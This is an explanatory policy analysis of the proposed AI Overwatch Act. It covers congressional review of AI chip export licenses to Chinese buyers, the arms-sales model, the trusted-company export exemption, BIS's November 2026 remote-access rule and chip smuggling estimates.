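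Read literally, the test rules out Tencent, along with Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are on the same list. It probably also rules out most large Chinese internet and cloud companies that are not on it. A buyer such as the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker would have a better chance of passing.

The drafters do not seem to have intended to exclude every Chinese buyer, however. If a country has a military-civil fusion policy, or a law that requires companies to help its security services, BIS must explain how the license conditions address the resulting threats. China has both, and BIS would have nothing to explain if they were enough to disqualify a buyer. The bill also contains a separate, explicit ban for restricted chips, which the drafters could have extended to the H200.

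An official who wanted to approve the sale could use this to argue that the Pentagon's list concerns a company's affiliations and not its conduct, that the government's information about Tencent is out of date, and that regular American inspections of the data center are an enforceable mechanism. These arguments are weak for a company on the list, but nobody outside the administration would have clear authority to reject them. The committees could object and hold hearings, but the courts could probably do little. The Pentagon could also remove the contradiction by taking Tencent off its list.

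Some experts doubt that anyone could honestly sign the certification for a buyer in mainland China. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, who found "significant verification challenges" in the H200 rule because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in the country. He also cites Chris McGuire, the former official, who argues that no policy allowing chip sales to China can be enforced. If McGuire is right, the mechanisms that BIS would have to certify do not exist.

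The certification would effectively ban sales to China's largest technology companies if BIS applied it literally. Otherwise, it would just add paperwork. BIS granted H200 licenses to all four listed companies, which suggests that the current administration would be lenient.

### The 30-day wait and the summer rule

BIS would have to wait at least 30 days after sending the package before it could approve a license. If it sent the package between July 10 and September 7, the wait would be 60 days, because Congress is usually away in August. The bill as introduced had no summer rule. The arms export law has none either, and its review periods keep running when Congress is in recess, according to *Arms Sales* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers.

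The cutoff dates would let BIS influence the length of the review. If it sent a notice on July 9, it could approve the sale on August 8, but if it sent the notice a day later, it would have to wait until September 8. For a notice sent on August 20, the wait would last until October 19, eleven days later than for a notice sent on September 8. The bill does not lengthen the review for the Christmas recess, so BIS could send a notice on December 15 and approve the sale on January 14. In even-numbered years, a resolution introduced in December would expire when that Congress ended on January 3, and its sponsors would have to start again with less than two weeks left.

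A drafting error in the June amendment undermines the summer rule. The amendment extends the time between notice and approval to 60 days in summer. But the provision that forbids BIS to issue the license if Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale still requires Congress to do so within 30 days of receiving the certification.

If BIS sent a notice on July 12, 2027, it could not approve the sale until September 10. But Congress would have to enact its resolution before August 11, and most of the extra time would come after that deadline. When members returned from recess in September, they would have a few days left to study the sale, but the deadline for stopping it under this provision would have passed.

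Congress could still pass the resolution in September, because a law that forbids a sale binds BIS with or without this provision. But an exporter might argue that the resolution came too late to have any effect. The negotiators could prevent this dispute by extending both periods to 60 days. The Senate bill's second provision also uses 30 days, but the mistake is harmless there because that provision sets no deadline for a resolution.

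### A sale from notice to veto

Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers, and it becomes law if the President signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

Suppose the Act is in force and the freeze is over. On Monday, March 1, 2027, BIS notifies the committees that it plans to license the sale of 50,000 H200 chips to Tencent. The timeline below assumes that the fast-track rules in the introduced text apply and that both chambers move about as quickly as those rules allow.

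| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The committees receive the notice |
| March 3 | A senator introduces a joint resolution against the sale |
| March 15 | The Senate committee has not acted within ten days, so a senator moves to bring the resolution to the floor |
| March 17 | The Senate passes it |
| March 19 | The House passes it and sends it to the President |
| March 31 | The President vetoes it on the last day allowed, and BIS can now issue the license |
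| April | Congress votes on whether to override the veto |

The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. By using all ten, the President could delay an override vote until after BIS had issued the license. To hold an override vote by March 30, Congress would have to send him the resolution by March 17, 16 days after the notice. In those 16 days, members would have to read the package, write the resolution and pass it in both chambers.

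Overriding a veto would be harder than meeting the timetable. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so 34 senators could sustain the veto. The 42 to 2 committee vote in January is a poor guide to how an override vote would go, since the same committee rejected Amo's statement against H200 sales. Many Republicans who want to review such sales may be unwilling to overrule a Republican president on a particular sale.

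An override in April would still have some value. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress can block an arms sale by law at any time until delivery, and the same reasoning applies to chips. A seller may deliver a large order in batches over several years, so a late resolution could stop most of the shipments if it prohibited the export itself. Congress could also put the prohibition into a spending bill that the President needed.

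### How the versions differ

| Version | Wait before approval | Provision for a joint resolution | Fast-track rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced text | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Committee text | 30 days, 60 in summer | Yes | Unclear |
| Senate bill | 30 days, 60 in summer | No | No |
| June amendment | 30 days, 60 in summer | Yes, with limits on its contents | No |
| Defense bill, as reported | 30 days | Unclear | Unclear |

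The introduced text borrowed its fast-track rules from the arms export law. In the Senate, the responsible committee has ten days to report on a resolution. After that, any senator who supports it can move to take it from the committee, with at most one hour of debate on the motion. The Senate then debates the resolution for no more than ten hours before voting, so opponents cannot filibuster it, and it can pass by a simple majority.

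The House rules are weaker because a resolution gets priority over most other business only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has approved it. The committee's chairman could therefore stop a resolution by never bringing it to a vote.

The June amendment has no fast-track rules, so a resolution would need the cooperation of the leaders who schedule votes in each chamber. In the Senate it would also usually need 60 votes to end debate. That requirement makes little difference to whether Congress can block a sale over a president's veto, because an override already takes 67 Senate votes if every senator votes. Fast-track rules matter mainly because they let a few senators force a vote that the leadership would rather avoid, which puts every senator on record.

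Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has often used such resolutions. Bloomberg Government's *Block Military Equipment Sales to Israel* (2026) describes two of them, one against the sale of $295 million worth of bulldozers and support, and the other against the sale of 12,000 bombs. The administration had approved the bulldozer sale in February 2025, more than a year before that analysis appeared.

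The June amendment also limits the licensing information in a resolution to the quantity and technical description of the chips and the name of the recipient. Congress could disclose that a proposed sale was for 50,000 H200s to Tencent, for example, but not the price or the license conditions. This is probably because resolutions are public, while license applications contain trade secrets, which the 2018 law generally keeps confidential.

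The Senate bill does not mention resolutions, but Congress does not need permission from an earlier law to pass a new one. Under either version, it could block a sale through ordinary legislation, and under the Senate bill it would face no 30-day deadline or limits on the wording.

### The arms-sales model

Mast based the review on section 36 of the 1976 Arms Export Control Act. Under that section, the State Department must notify Congress 30 days before it licenses an American company to export major defense equipment worth at least $14 million, or other military goods and services worth at least $50 million. For NATO members and five other allies, the notice period is 15 days and the thresholds are higher.

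Most of the bargaining takes place before that formal notice. Since 1976 the executive branch has privately told the committees about planned sales, and since 2012 it has generally done so 20 to 40 days in advance, depending on the weapon and the country. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and raise concerns about the buyer. The chairman or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can place a "hold" on the sale, and the State Department then usually waits until it has settled the dispute.

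No law requires the department to respect a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold by Meeks. It later overrode his hold on arms for the United Arab Emirates, according to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*. Stimson, a Washington research institute, calls holds one of the few practical tools Congress has for intervening in arms sales.

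The administration's defenders describe the Israeli case differently. JNS's *Administration acts to arm Israel* reports that the State Department had answered Meeks's questions and offered him briefings, that both Republican chairmen supported the sales, and that Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, had lifted her own hold. On that account, Meeks had his chance to review the sales and was outvoted. In both accounts, a hold works only as long as the administration chooses to honor it, which is the point that matters for chips.

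The AI Overwatch Act does not provide for an informal stage, though BIS could create one voluntarily. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks it would be a mistake to require one by law, because the arms process works through confidence and mutual interest. But he doubts that the same habits would develop under an administration that opposes the Act's purpose. Without them, he argues, Congress would have to either let sales through without time to evaluate them or block them on incomplete information.

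In three other respects the Act differs from the arms law:

- **Emergencies.** The president can skip the review of an arms sale by declaring an emergency. In March 2026 alone, the administration did so for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait. The Act has no such exception. Khawam considers that defensible, since it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require the United States to send AI chips to China.
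- **Later changes.** If a seller upgrades weapons after Congress has reviewed the sale, the president must report the change at least 45 days before delivery. The Act has no similar rule. BIS could show the committees a license with strict conditions and relax them after approval, and the texts do not make clear whether the amended license would need a new notice.
- **Shipments.** The leaders of either foreign affairs committee can jointly demand 30 days' notice before government-to-government arms shipments leave. The Act gives the committees no further information once BIS has approved a license.

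### About 300 resolutions and no blocked sale

By May 2022, members of Congress had introduced 274 resolutions against arms sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022). Khawam puts the current total at about 300. Only one of the 274 became law, a 1985 resolution that led President Reagan to postpone an arms sale to Jordan. Even so, the Service concludes that Congress has never blocked a sale with a joint resolution.

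Congress came closest to blocking a sale in 1986, after Reagan proposed on April 8 to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia, including 200 launchers for the shoulder-fired Stinger and 600 reloads. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 on May 6, and the House by 356 to 62 the next day. Both majorities were well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21 but took the Stingers out of the package. On June 5 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

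In the 2019 dispute over arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the administration avoided the waiting period altogether. On May 24, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to push through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 on June 20. The House passed three of the resolutions on July 17, President Trump vetoed them on July 24, and the Senate failed to override him on July 29.

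That was 66 days after the notice, more than twice the 30 days that the AI Overwatch Act would allow. In 1986 Congress took 58 days to reach its override vote. Neither was slow for Congress, and in both cases a majority of each chamber opposed the sale. Under the Act, BIS could have issued a chip license about a month before either override vote.

Opposition in Congress has changed some sales without blocking them. Saudi Arabia did not get the Stinger missiles proposed in the 1986 package. In 1981, Reagan made written commitments about a sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia before the Senate narrowly let it proceed, and Congress later required him to certify that those commitments had been met. In 2016, after members of Congress objected to helping Pakistan pay for eight F-16 fighters, the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and Pakistan let the offer expire.

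These cases are a reasonable argument for review, but the presidents involved had reasons to compromise. Reagan could count on one vote fewer than he needed. The Obama administration needed Congress to release money for the F-16s. A chip sale requires no money from Congress, so a president would have less to bargain over.

### Is the review constitutional?

Critics of the Act, some of them close to the administration, argue that it would interfere with the President's authority over foreign affairs. The courts have held that Congress cannot limit some presidential powers in that area, such as the power to recognize foreign governments. But the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. Congress gave BIS its authority over chip exports, and can attach conditions to that authority or take it back.

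The best-known limit on such conditions comes from *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service had decided to let him stay in the United States. The House of Representatives then voted on its own to cancel that decision, as immigration law allowed. The Court ruled that the House could not do this, because a measure that changes someone's legal rights must pass both chambers and be presented to the president.

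The ruling also affected arms sales. Since 1974, Congress had been able to block a sale by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president neither signs nor vetoes. Because that procedure also left the president out, Congress replaced it with the joint resolution in February 1986, shortly before Reagan's missile sale. Both chambers voted against that sale within 30 days, which would have stopped it under the old procedure.

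The AI Overwatch Act stays within the limit set in *Chadha* because it uses joint resolutions or, in the Senate bill, no resolutions at all. That limit is also why the Act gives the two committees information but no power to stop a sale. A binding committee hold would raise the same problem as the House's vote against Chadha, with even fewer members involved.

Khawam adds that no court has struck down the arms-sales procedure in 50 years. This is limited evidence that the procedure is constitutional, because Congress has never used a joint resolution to block a sale over a president's objection, so nobody has had a blocked sale to challenge in court. Congress's power to regulate commerce is the stronger argument. Together with Congress's earlier export bans, it makes the constitutional case against the Act hard to make.

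Issa may be right that Congress is a poor regulator because its members lack the time and expertise to judge license applications, but that alone would not make their review unconstitutional.

### Is notice worth having if Congress cannot block a sale?

Supporters of the review point out that Congress can learn a lot from a notice even if it never passes a resolution. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) makes the same comparison with arms sales that Mast did. Khawam thinks a notice requirement would make an administration use political capital on each controversial sale, since it would have to defend the sale before the chips shipped.

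The details of the H200 licenses became public only months after BIS had approved them. Under the Act, Mast's committee would have received the proposed license for Tencent's 150,000 chips, with its conditions and the reasoning behind it, a month before BIS approved it. Members could also have asked why Maginfra and New Matrix, the two suspected front companies, appeared in the licenses before BIS decided.

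The bill requires notice to two committees but does not require anyone to publish the packages, so a chairman who supported a sale could keep the details quiet. Khawam expects the notices to bring sales into public view, but that would depend on the committees releasing them or a member introducing a resolution.

Opponents can argue that the review adds delay and uncertainty to sales that Congress will almost never stop. A Chinese company planning a data center could not be sure of getting its H200s until the 30 days had passed, and it might order Huawei's chips instead. BIS would also have to prepare four certifications and the supporting analyses for every license, including small ones. Issa's suggestion of moving the review to the start of the process would reduce the delay, because Congress and BIS could examine an application at the same time. But the committees would then see the application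 before BIS had settled the license conditions or done the analysis.

The delay seems minor for large sales. Nvidia says its H200 licenses took more than six months of government review, so another 30 days would lengthen the process by about a sixth at most. The wait would be harder on a customer that needed to replace a broken chip. Exempting sales below a minimum size, as the arms law does, would solve that problem, but companies might then split large orders to qualify.

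The value of the notices would also depend on the president. Trump's administration has overridden holds on arms sales and might ignore the committees' complaints about chips too. But the notice requirement has no expiry date in the introduced text, the Senate bill or the June amendment, so it would apply to later presidents, who might be more willing to change a sale to satisfy Congress.

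## How would the bill make exports to other countries easier?

The AI Overwatch Act would let approved US companies ship advanced chips to their own data centers in most of the world without two of the licenses that BIS can now require. The bill calls such a company a "trusted United States person". BIS would approve each company once instead of requiring it to apply for those licenses for every shipment.

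The exemption has been in the bill since December 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) promotes it as "Accelerating Exports to Allies". That overstates the change, because BIS already lets companies send these chips to most of the closest US allies without a license.

### The two license requirements

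Section 742.6 of the export rules contains BIS's "regional stability" controls, which depend mainly on where a product is going. Since October 2023, it has required a license to send advanced AI chips to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and more than 20 additional countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS added the last group partly because it feared Chinese companies would get chips through those countries. The section also covers sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country.

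Section 744.23 bases its license requirement on how the buyer will use the product. Exporters need a license when they know that the product will go into a supercomputer in China or another embargoed country, or will help make advanced chips there.

Nearly all the practical benefit would come from lifting the license requirements in section 742.6. Lifting those in section 744.23 would add little, because most of that section concerns embargoed countries, which the exemption does not cover.

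Khawam writes that "even transfers to close allies can require complex licensing". This is much truer of the Emirates and Saudi Arabia than of Germany or Japan, where an American cloud company normally needs no license under section 742.6 for its own data center. The exemption could still matter in Germany or Japan if BIS later amended section 742.6 to require licenses there, because trusted companies would be exempt automatically.

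Other export rules would still apply. For example, a trusted company would need a license to send chips to a firm on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a security risk.

### Where the chips can go, and who must own them

In the Senate bill and Mast's June amendment, the exemption does not cover chips going to Hong Kong, Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, the arms embargo list. Exempt chips must also "remain under the ownership and control" of the trusted company or its subsidiary once they are in operation.

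The introduced text excluded only the countries of concern as destinations. A trusted company could therefore have sent B200s to Belarus, a close ally of Russia, without either license. The later versions rule that out because they exclude destinations in Country Group D:5, which includes Belarus.

The exemption refers to the group without a date, while the definition of a country of concern uses the group as it stood on January 1, 2026. If BIS added a country to the group in 2028, trusted companies would lose the exemption for new shipments there.

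The ownership condition excludes ordinary sales from the exemption. The exemption could apply if Microsoft shipped 10,000 chips to its own data center in Riyadh, but not if Nvidia sold them to a Saudi company. Microsoft also could not use the exemption for chips it planned to hand over to a Saudi partner once the data center opened.

Some financing arrangements might not qualify either. AI companies sometimes have investors set up a separate entity that buys the chips and leases them to the operator, which then controls the chips but doesn't own them. BIS would have to decide whether such a lease met the condition, and the words "ownership and control" suggest it would not.

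### The standards BIS would have to write

BIS would have 90 days after the bill became law to ask for public comments and issue rules on who can qualify. If the President signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the rules would be due on March 31, 2027. The bill sets no deadline for BIS to approve any company. The rules would have to include these standards:

- "Reasonable" security, including physical security, cybersecurity, control of remote access, and safe repair and disposal of chips.
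- No more than half of the company's computing power in covered chips outside the United States, measured by TPP.
- No more than 10 percent of the company's ultimate ownership in the hands of entities based mainly in countries of concern.
- "Robust" checks on customers.
- A preference for chips and components from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.
- A yearly audit or attestation.

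The later versions added the customer checks. They also changed the ownership limit to an "aggregate" of 10 percent, which makes it clearer that BIS should add up separate stakes. Three Chinese investors with 4 percent each would then put a company over the limit.

An attestation is a statement signed by the company itself, so BIS could meet the last standard without requiring an outside audit. The yearly check would not cover the preference for American-supporting factories, and BIS would have to decide how much extra cost or delay a company should accept to satisfy that preference.

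These are minimum standards, and BIS could add others. The bill has no procedure for removing a company that broke the rules. BIS could presumably write one, but companies would want to know what it was before they spent billions of dollars on a data center that depended on their status.

### A data center in Abu Dhabi

An American cloud company that wanted to install 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a new data center in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, would today need a license under section 742.6. Microsoft, for example, said in November 2025 that it had obtained US licenses for chips it was sending to the Emirates.

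The Emirates are not in Country Group D:5, so the company could use the exemption. The same is true of Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Iraq and Iran, which also border the Gulf, are in the group. The ban on restricted chips such as the B200 would not affect this shipment, because the buyer is American.

The company would next have to check how much computing power it has at home. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000.

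100,000 × 36,000 = 3.6 billion TPP

If the company had no other covered chips abroad, it would need at least 3.6 billion TPP in the United States, or about 227,000 H200s. If it already had 50,000 H200s in Europe, it would need about 277,000 in the United States. Buying more chips for its American data centers would allow it to install more abroad.

The American company would also have to keep owning the chips it placed in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati partner could own the land, the building and the power supply, since the condition concerns only the chips. If a joint venture owned the chips, meeting the condition would depend on whether the venture counted as the American company's subsidiary, a term the bill does not define. It would almost certainly count if the American company held 80 percent of it, but probably not if the company held 30 percent.

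Under a plan announced in May 2025, for example, the Emirati company G42 would build Stargate UAE, a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If G42 owned the chips, the shipments would still need licenses even though American companies ran the data center.

### Earlier programs for approved companies

BIS has pre-approved particular buyers before. In 2007 it created the "validated end-user" program, which let approved companies in China receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. It extended the program to India later that year. The program eventually covered Chinese factories owned by the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, but in August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw their approvals. A company whose status rests only on BIS's rules can lose it this way. The Act would write its exemption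 into law, so BIS could not abolish it, although BIS would control who qualified.

In the fall of 2024 BIS added a version for data centers. Both American and foreign operators could apply, and applicants had to give BIS information about their customers and agree to inspections. The Act is narrower because only a US company can qualify. But approval would cover the whole company, and the Act does not require BIS to inspect each site.

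The closest precedent is part of the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025. That rule would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, but it exempted most sales to 18 close allies. It generally limited other countries outside the arms embargo to 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a special status that let them build data centers abroad without using up those national limits.

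An American company with that status would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, as the Act also requires. It could have put no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. The Act has neither of the last two limits. The table compares the two sets of rules for a company with computing power equal to 1 million H200s.

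| Limit, in H200 equivalents | AI diffusion rule | AI Overwatch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the United States | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Maximum outside the United States and the 18 allies | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Maximum in the United Arab Emirates | 70,000 | 500,000 |

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected, among other things, that the rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class partners. The Act sets no national limits, so it would let one company put half of its computing power in a single Gulf state. The bill would not stop BIS from adding a limit for each country to its standards.

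### Who would gain?

Khawam names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle as examples of companies that could qualify. All four have large data centers in the United States, so they could expand considerably abroad while keeping half of their computing power at home, as the rule requires. A smaller American company with 5,000 H200s at home could install no more than the equivalent of 5,000 abroad.

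Foreign operators would not get the same relief. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Under the Act, both companies would still need permission to buy more, while an American competitor could build nearby without a license.

A foreign company might try to qualify as a trusted company through an American subsidiary. The 2018 export law counts any company organized under US law as a United States person, and the Act limits ownership only from countries of concern. An Emirati fund could therefore own most of a trusted company unless BIS wrote a stricter standard. But the American subsidiary would have to own the chips and keep at least half of its own computing power in the United States, which would be expensive.

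BIS would also have to "consider options" for extending the program to allied countries, but it would not have to admit anyone. The bill as introduced referred simply to US allies, which could have included Qatar and Kuwait, since the United States designates both as major non-NATO allies. The later versions instead use BIS's Country Group A, which includes Japan, South Korea and most of Europe but none of the Gulf monarchies, so G42 and Humain would probably be excluded even from an expanded program.

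### Would this tie allies to American technology?

Supporters argue that slow licensing could push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. They say that if an American cloud company can open a data center quickly, local businesses and government agencies will build their software on American chips and services, and switching to a Chinese system later will be costly. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) says that allies would get the best AI while the United States kept "ownership, oversight, and strategic leverage."

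China is not yet a strong competitor in this market. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them to companies in China, so a Gulf state that wanted 100,000 advanced chips could not easily have bought them from Huawei. The argument for easier exports becomes stronger if Chinese production grows, because customers who have built on American systems would have less reason to switch.

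A host government that wants its own AI infrastructure may not want to depend on an American company that Washington can order to cut off service. The Act would make it easier to rent from an American company, but not to own the chips. Some governments might respond by looking for other suppliers, which the Act's supporters hope to prevent.

### Could a trusted company rent chips to Chinese customers?

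A Chinese company could use the chips without owning them by renting computing power over the internet from the data center in Abu Dhabi. The American company would still own and control every chip, which would satisfy both conditions of the exemption.

The standards might prevent this, but they don't clearly require BIS to do so. The security standard is meant to stop "illicit" access, which does not obviously include access through a lawful rental contract. The American company would learn who its customers were through the customer checks, but the bill does not specify which customers the company must refuse. BIS could ban rentals to companies headquartered in countries of concern, or only require the American company to keep records of those rentals.

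The exemption might weaken BIS's own controls. If BIS tried to limit such rentals through a license requirement in section 742.6 or 744.23, trusted companies would not need the license. BIS could avoid this by putting the limit in another section or making it a condition of trusted status.

Still, a large American cloud company is probably a safer owner than an unknown local dealer. It is less likely to smuggle chips because it has a reputation to protect and a lot of business that the US government could punish. But those risks may not stop it from renting chips to Chinese customers, since that may be legal.

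### Is the exemption still in the defense bill?

The bill may not make exports to other countries easier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee in December 2025 and the Senate Banking Committee in May 2026 both listed faster exports to allies among its main provisions. The Office of Senator Jim Banks left them out of its list in July, when the Act entered the Senate's defense bill.

The same list describes other changes to the Act, including new certifications modeled on the H200 rule. One is that an export will not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties". BIS would certify this before approving a license. If the exemption survived, the certification would not cover a trusted company's shipment to Abu Dhabi, because that shipment would need no license.

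The press release does not mention the exemption, but it also leaves out the bill's cancellation of existing licenses, so the omission does not show that negotiators removed the exemption. Faisal's account of the leaders' agreement in December does not make clear whether they removed it either. If the negotiators did remove it, BIS could still create a similar program under its existing powers, as it did for data centers in 2024, but a later administration could withdraw that program without asking Congress.

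## How could Chinese companies still get advanced computing power?

The AI Overwatch Act regulates chip sales to Chinese companies. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip might instead rent one in another country, buy a smuggled one, use a type of chip that the Act excludes, or buy one made in China. The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, two bills expected to advance through Congress with the Act, address some of these alternatives.

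### Why renting a chip is not an export

Suppose an AI developer in Shanghai wants to train a model on Nvidia B200s, which it can't legally buy. It rents B200s by the hour from a data center company in Malaysia, uploads its code and training data, and downloads the weights when training finishes. It gets the same model it would have trained in Shanghai, without any chips going to China.

US export rules long did not restrict providing access to computing power. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) concluded that the rules do not apply to a company that provides computing capacity, because it is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The company also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS noted some limits, for example that sending controlled software to the customer would still be an export,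 and that no American could knowingly provide computing power for chemical or biological weapons.

BIS was answering a question about customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs", well before anyone trained large AI models in the cloud. But BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the abandoned AI diffusion rule was also meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centers.

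Selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips had become a scandal by late 2026. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Nvidia controversy, is suspected of doing this.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on November 19. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS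 rule that was not written by BIS."

The rule regulates the chips that the data center rents out, without redefining renting as an export. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the arms embargo list, which includes China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot safely ignore obvious signs that its chips will be used this way.

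A volume is significant if it totals more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 334 B200s

BIS will review applications case by case.

The rule also covers data centers that change how they use chips they already own. If a Malaysian company bought its chips to serve local banks and later rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese developer, it would need a license, because a new use in the same country counts as an in-country transfer. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that keep serving them without one will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more chips.

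Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

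The Act would exempt trusted United States persons only from sections 742.6 and 744.23 of the export rules. BIS put the remote-access control in a new section, 744.24, so a trusted American company that rented 1,000 H200s in Abu Dhabi to Tencent would still need a license for those chips.

### What the rule still allows

A Chinese company can rent up to 757 H200s from a foreign data center without triggering the requirement. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. The same training would take about five months on 757 H200s. A company could therefore train a model like V3 while staying below the threshold, but not one that needs the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that leading developers now use.

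BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system, so a company that rented a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers might stay below the threshold at each one. That arrangement would work for running finished models, which a company can do in many places at once, but much less well for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

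The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a customer sees. BIS considers them less dangerous than other AI, but they can run on the same chips that train language models. To tell whether the exemption applies, a data center company would have to know what its customer is computing, and in 2009 BIS was told that cloud providers could not see that.

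The rule's scope leaves two other gaps. It covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it apparently doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents chips that stay in Virginia. It also doesn't cover Nvidia's H20, which falls outside the control numbers the rule uses, although the AI Overwatch Act would cover that chip.

The rule could also change soon. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster urges companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

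### Senator McCormick's provision

No published version of the AI Overwatch Act would restrict such rentals, because the license requirement depends on who receives the chip, not on who later rents it.

The version in the final defense bill may differ. According to Faisal, it targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers and includes language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the Banking Committee. The wording has not been published, so it is unclear whether the provision would copy BIS's rule, strengthen it, or only require BIS to write one.

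Even copying the control into law unchanged would prevent BIS from repealing it without Congress. A stronger provision could require BIS to refuse large rentals of restricted chips, as it must refuse sales of them, or could extend the control to data centers in the United States.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Smugglers already ignore the existing license rules. They typically work through companies in third countries, which claim to be buying the chips for themselves.

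Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 equaled the price of about 89,000 H200s, well below that median. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, after the administration tightened its export controls.

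A larger figure comes from the Megaspeed affair. The Information, which published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, also alleges that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That would buy about 260,000 H200s at $27,000 each. But the figure doesn't measure smuggling if some of those chips were in data centers outside China and Chinese customers used them remotely, which was not in itself against the rules.

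Court cases give firmer evidence, but only about smugglers who were caught. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department disclosed that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme. They did not charge Super Micro.

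Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On December 3, 2026, he conceded to the Senate that smuggling happens. His concession weakens the case against tracking chips but does not help show which estimate is more accurate.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check that exported AI chips are where they should be. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a version for the defense bill in June 2026. Under that version, the department would report on possible methods within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days, and require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year.

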